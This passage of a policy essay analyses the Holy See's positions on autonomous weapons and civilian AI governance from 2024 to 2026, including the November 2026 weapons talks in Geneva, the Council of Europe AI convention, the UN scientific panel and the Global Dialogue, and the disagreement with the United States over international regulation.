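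The United States argued in a 2018 paper to the expert group that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for instance through more accurate targeting. If that is true, it defeats much of the legal argument. The moral claim would remain, but it would be harder to defend, since more civilians would die under a ban and they have the same dignity as everyone else. The Holy See needs an answer to this, and its strongest evidence would be of harms that can occur even when each weapon is accurate. For example, two very accurate systems could still start a battle that neither government wanted. In the 2026 paper, the Holy See warned that unforeseen interactions between opposing algorithms could cause rapid, uncontrollable escalation, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

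Another objection is that rivals would not comply. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, argued in 2021 that promises from Russia or China would probably be empty. This is an objection to the proposed remedy, and it is serious for the moratorium, which would begin before any system of inspection existed. It does not answer the legal or moral argument against the weapons, because a rival's use of a weapon does not make it lawful or right. The objection does have a moral side, since governments have a duty to protect their people, and according to InfoVaticana the Holy See's paper does not question the legitimacy of armed defence.

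### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. On 30 October, Pope Leo had urged the participants to act, writing that decisions on the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). The Holy See's paper asked for human "control", which is a stronger requirement, because an officer who watches a swarm of drones and can call it back has oversight but may not have chosen any of its targets.

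In the paper, which also drew on *Magnifica humanitas*, the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium and a binding agreement. It wanted states to ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or is likely to cause "accidental human casualties", and to regulate the rest. Ships on the open sea, for example, could still be allowed to use autonomous guns to shoot down incoming missiles. Humanitarian law permits some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive, but the proposed wording on accidental casualties seems to permit none. It would therefore rule out many autonomous attacks on tanks or radar stations near a town.

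By the conference's mid-point, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text under negotiation nevertheless grew weaker over two days.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
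|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
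| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both countries. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The Holy See therefore got neither the moratorium nor a mandate for a treaty, and the Secretary-General's 2026 target can no longer be met.

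The Holy See's paper is dated Thursday, 19 November, the day the alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" appeared, so it probably came too late to change many positions. Even an earlier paper might not have helped, since 98 governments could not persuade Russia.

Supporters of a treaty could now go through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Holy See ratified on the day it opened for signature. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons negotiated without the United States and Russia could have the same weakness.

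## Civilian AI at the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

For about a decade, the Holy See has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. On civilian AI, it first asked for a binding treaty on AI in general, but its diplomats have since asked mostly for looser arrangements.

### The treaty request

Every 1 January the Catholic Church marks the World Day of Peace, for which the pope writes a message to governments as well as believers. In the 2024 message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) urged the world's nations to adopt "a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use" of AI "in its many forms". He repeated the appeal a few weeks later in his message for World Communications Day.

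The wording covers development as well as use, so it would apply to companies before they release anything. Francis expected states to keep regulating AI at home, and international organisations to help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. He wanted the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.

Francis did not say what the treaty should contain, but other parts of the message suggest some possible provisions. He worried about software that decides who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance. He wanted producers, deployers and public authorities to bear clear legal responsibility for systems that manipulate people's choices. He also thought it unwise to presume that developers would act ethically, and asked for new or strengthened bodies to examine ethical issues and protect the people affected.

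One treaty could hardly regulate every use of AI in detail. Francis noted that scientists and technologists have no single definition of AI, and a program that assesses mortgage applications raises different problems from a chatbot. Negotiators would probably have to settle for general principles that each country would apply through its own laws.

### The treaty that already exists

Negotiators in Strasbourg were already close to finishing such a treaty when Francis wrote. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join. The Holy See, an observer at the Council, took part in the negotiations, although Francis did not mention them in his message. Negotiators did much of the drafting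 in private, so it is hard to tell what the Holy See's delegates contributed.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has an article on human dignity and individual autonomy, and others on oversight, accountability and remedies. Because a court is a public authority, the state would have to give a prisoner whose judge relied on a risk score enough information to contest the decision. Someone refused a loan by a private bank has a weaker claim, because each party may either apply the convention's obligations to companies not acting on a government's behalf or take other measures. The United States had pressed for this compromise. The convention does not cover national defence.

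The first ten signatories of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, included the European Union, Britain and the United States, as well as tiny Andorra and San Marino. The Holy See did not sign then, nor in February 2025, when Canada and Japan, which are also observers at the Council, signed during the Paris summit. Its delegates did not mention the convention in their statements on AI in New York in May and June 2026. Its reasons are unclear. Andorra and San Marino show that a state needs no AI industry to sign, and critics can easily object that the Holy See calls for a binding treaty but stays out of one it helped to negotiate.

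### From a treaty to a framework

Cardinal Parolin spoke at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York on 23 September 2024, eighteen days after the convention opened for signature. He did not mention the convention or repeat Francis's request for a treaty. In *Statement by H.E. Cardinal Pietro Parolin*, Parolin (2024) said there was "an urgent need to regulate" AI and asked for "a regulatory framework for AI ethics". This was a softer request, since a framework can be a set of voluntary guidelines as well as a treaty. It was also more specific about content, since Parolin wanted the framework to cover the whole life of a system and address data protection, accountability, bias and employment.

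Governments at the summit adopted a Pact for the Future and, in its annex on digital technology, agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Parolin took note of the pact and entered reservations about its language on reproductive health and gender. He entered none about AI, so the Holy See evidently had no serious objection to the UN's plans.

The Holy See made an even softer request in July 2025, in a message to AI for Good, an annual Geneva summit organised by the UN's International Telecommunication Union. *Message of the Holy Father* (2025), which Parolin signed for Pope Leo XIV, encouraged participants to establish "a coordinated local and global governance of AI". It called for regulatory frameworks centred on the human person, but omitted the previous year's list of subjects and did not say who should write the rules. It also extended responsibility beyond those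 who develop and manage AI to those who use it.

The audience may partly explain why the Holy See did not ask for a treaty at AI for Good, since the companies, researchers and officials who meet there cannot conclude one. But Parolin had not asked for one at the Summit of the Future either, although heads of government attended.

### *Magnifica humanitas* and the design of AI

Leo presented *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 25 May 2026. It calls for robust regulation, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Leo wrote that responsibility "must be clearly defined at every stage", from those who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions.

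The passage on design has the largest consequences for governance. Leo argued that ethics must examine how a system is built and "what vision of the human person and society is embedded" in its data and models, as well as whether people use it for good or bad purposes. The Holy See (2026) quoted this at the UN three weeks later and said that every system embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises.

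American hospitals and insurers used a program to find patients who needed extra care, but its designers had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The people who used the program wanted to help the sick, but their good intentions made no difference because the designers had chosen to measure spending instead of illness.

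Francis had already asked for "ethics by design" in his treaty message, and he told the G7 that no innovation is neutral. Leo's version has a clearer practical consequence. If data and models must be examined ethically, a code of conduct for users would not be enough. Someone would also need access to the data and models, which companies usually treat as trade secrets.

Language models make such an examination harder. Their developers choose the training data and the goals, but much of a model's behaviour emerges during training, and developers often discover it only by testing the trained model. An inspector who read only the design documents would miss this behaviour. Applying Leo's principle therefore requires testing finished systems as well as examining their designers' intentions.

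### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on civilian AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report but may not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others compare approaches, and it cannot adopt or enforce binding rules.

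The Holy See supported both the panel and the Dialogue. In May 2026 it called the preparations for the first Dialogue "a key opportunity" to raise AI's ethical implications (Holy See, 2026). On 19 June it addressed the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It welcomed their task of assessing risks and called careful assessment "an act of responsibility" rather than an obstacle to progress. It also warned that technology was outpacing national and international rules, but it did not ask for a treaty, which the panel could not have provided.

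A scientific panel can provide only part of what the Holy See wants. Its members can find out how often a program misjudges asylum seekers and whether it does worse with people from some countries, but no experiment can determine whether a government owes an asylum seeker a decision made by a person.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by urging governments to move from broad principles to implementation.

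Archbishop Balestrero was more precise about human control there than Parolin had been. He said that "every critical choice made by an automated system must be subject to human oversight", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*. He also asked for transparency in automated decisions and a chain of accountability from developers to deployers, Isabella H. de Carvalho reported for Vatican News. His reason was that only persons have "full moral causality", so responsibility has to stay with human decision-makers.

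Balestrero's demand about critical choices is too strong if it means a person must approve each one. A car's automatic emergency brake makes a critical choice in a fraction of a second, and if the driver had to confirm it, the car would hit the pedestrian. Balestrero warned against putting speed and efficiency before the impact on human lives, but here speed saves lives. His demand makes more sense if oversight can also apply to the system as a whole. Engineers test the brake, a regulator approves it, and somebody answers for it if it fails. In cases involving prisoners or asylum seekers, a person usually has time to decide each one, so the stricter reading is workable there.

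Two more Vatican texts reached Geneva that week, and only one contained requests about regulation. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), addressed to the AI for Good summit on 8 July, Parolin introduced a video about the encyclical and offered dialogue, but requested nothing about regulation. The next day Vatican City State, which had its own delegation at a parallel UN forum on digital development, asked for "solid legal frameworks" to guarantee independent oversight and adequate information for users. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026), it also asked for rules on data ownership and for norms that identify who will answer for a decision. This was the most legal language of the three texts, but it did not amount to a request for a treaty, since each country could write such frameworks for itself.

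### Governance and limits

Balestrero also told the Dialogue that he was asking for robust governance but did not want limits on AI "as obstacles for their own sake". Eleven weeks later, Parolin told a UN meeting on AI and human development in New York that it was "necessary to embrace the concept of limits", even if this at first seemed contrary to the idea of progress, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*.

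The two statements are compatible because Balestrero rejected only pointless limits. His demand for human oversight is a limit, since it would prevent companies from selling systems that make critical choices unsupervised. But hardly anyone wants to restrict AI for the sake of restricting it, so his remark rules out very few limits. He was probably trying to reassure governments and companies that suspect the Church is hostile to technology.

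Parolin justified limits by saying that technologies were advancing in unpredictable ways, which made it difficult to assess their long-term effects on human dignity. This supports restrictions before anyone has proved harm, and here the difference in emphasis could matter. If a company wanted to sell a companion chatbot for small children, nobody would know how it would affect them as adults, because no generation has grown up with one. On Parolin's reasoning, a government could delay the product until it knew more. The company could quote Balestrero and call the delay an obstacle for its own sake, but Balestrero could correctly reply that the delay has a purpose, which is to protect children.

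The harm from delay is also uncertain. If a government delays a program that detects cancer, some patients will die who would have been saved, and nobody can say in advance how many. Vatican City State accepted in July that careful evaluation "may require a slower pace when adopting AI", but it did not discuss who would be harmed by the delay. The argument for delay is much stronger for the chatbot than for the cancer program, because children can do without the chatbot.

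Parolin did not name a particular limit, and the idea has an older, more spiritual meaning in Vatican texts. Francis wrote in his treaty message of a "sense of limit", meaning that human beings are mortal and risk losing control of themselves if they try to overcome every boundary through technology. Someone could accept this and still oppose every proposed restriction on AI.

Leo XIV (2026) was more concrete in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address to a Vatican meeting of AI researchers on 30 October 2026. He said that people have a responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, refuse applications of AI, and that a reliable system that serves people is more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He wanted human oversight of decisions affecting human life and freedom,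 as well as of the use of force. The Italian word for oversight here, *controllo*, can mean either checking or control, so he may have been asking for as much as the Holy See's weapons paper did.

### The missing institutions

In the same speech, Leo said that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known and that the world now needed institutions able to put them into practice, "particularly effective international institutions", as quoted in English in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. The Associated Press reported that he called this the "most urgent" challenge, but the Italian text says "perhaps the most urgent".

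Leo had a sympathetic audience. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and the participants included its chairman, Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His diagnosis is nonetheless plausible. The Rome Call set out six principles in 2020, and the G7, Paris and New Delhi texts added more, but none of them gave an outside body the power to inspect an AI company.

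Leo XIV wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. This was more specific than Parolin's "coordinated local and global governance" because it described what the institutions should do. Leo left open whether governments should create a new body or strengthen an existing one. The Holy See had proposed an international organisation for AI in 2021, but Parolin did not revive the idea at the Summit of the Future or in his messages to AI for Good.

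The International Atomic Energy Agency, of which the Holy See is a full member, is an obvious template for an AI agency. Its inspectors can count fuel rods and seal storage rooms. Inspectors of AI could find large data centres and count their chips, but they could not restrict access to a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. Such an agency would therefore be better at supervising the few companies that train the largest models than at controlling what everyone else does with copies.

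Leo also opposed proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, on grounds of accountability. He warned that this could leave victims facing "a faceless entity". Companies are legal persons that victims can sue, but they normally have assets to pay damages. If a developer could make its program legally responsible and leave it with no money, a victim who won in court would receive nothing.

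### The American objection

The United States opposes the kind of institution that Leo described. At the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, where Archbishop Gallagher asked for a weapons treaty, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred national sovereignty and cooperation between governments. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel's members, arguing that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Paraguay cast the only other vote against, and 117 countries voted in favour.

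This is a weak objection to the panel, because forty experts who may not prescribe policies do not control anything. It is a stronger objection to an international regulator. Voters can remove a national government that regulates AI badly, but not an international agency. The many UN members that censor their citizens would have a say in the agency's rules. Governments that negotiate by consensus are also slow, and might still be arguing about one generation of models when companies released the next.

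Catholic teaching gives this objection some support. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well, and Vatican City State asked in Geneva for AI oversight that respects this principle. But the principle also permits a higher authority to act where lower ones cannot cope. Francis based his call for a treaty on the "global scale" of AI, and for some problems he was right. A country can regulate how its own courts use a risk score, but it cannot by itself protect its citizens from a model trained abroad that helps criminals attack hospitals everywhere.

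Parolin replied more directly on 16 September 2026, at a conference in the Italian parliament. According to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*, he was worried that some countries "want to go it alone", and he wanted everyone to help establish common rules that could "genuinely govern this phenomenon". This was closer to Francis's original request than anything Parolin had said at the Summit of the Future, though he still did not use the word "treaty" or name the countries in the remarks reported. He added that the future of humanity seemed to him to be at stake. A week earlier the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. If they are even roughly right, a country that goes it alone also risks everyone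 else's lives.

The Vatican's better reply to Kratsios concerns the power of technology companies. He treated centralised control as something that international bodies would introduce, but a few companies already hold much of it. Balestrero warned in July about the concentration of technology in their hands. In New York, Parolin feared that those with the greatest technical and economic resources might "impose their own particular vision of reality", as Catholic Culture reported. Americans cannot vote out a UN agency, but Kenyans cannot vote out the management of an American AI company either, so leaving AI to national governments does not make it answerable to most of the people it affects. An international agency might not do better, since the same companies would lobby it.

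Leo XIV and the Trump administration also disagree about competition. The administration titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Leo XIV told the researchers that people who see AI merely as a race to be won may look only at the finishing line and forget those left behind. An American official could answer that China is racing too, and that a country that slowed down alone would let a less free government set the standards. That is a reason for common rules that bind both countries. A treaty that the United States refused to join would not bind the government with authority over the companies that make the strongest models.
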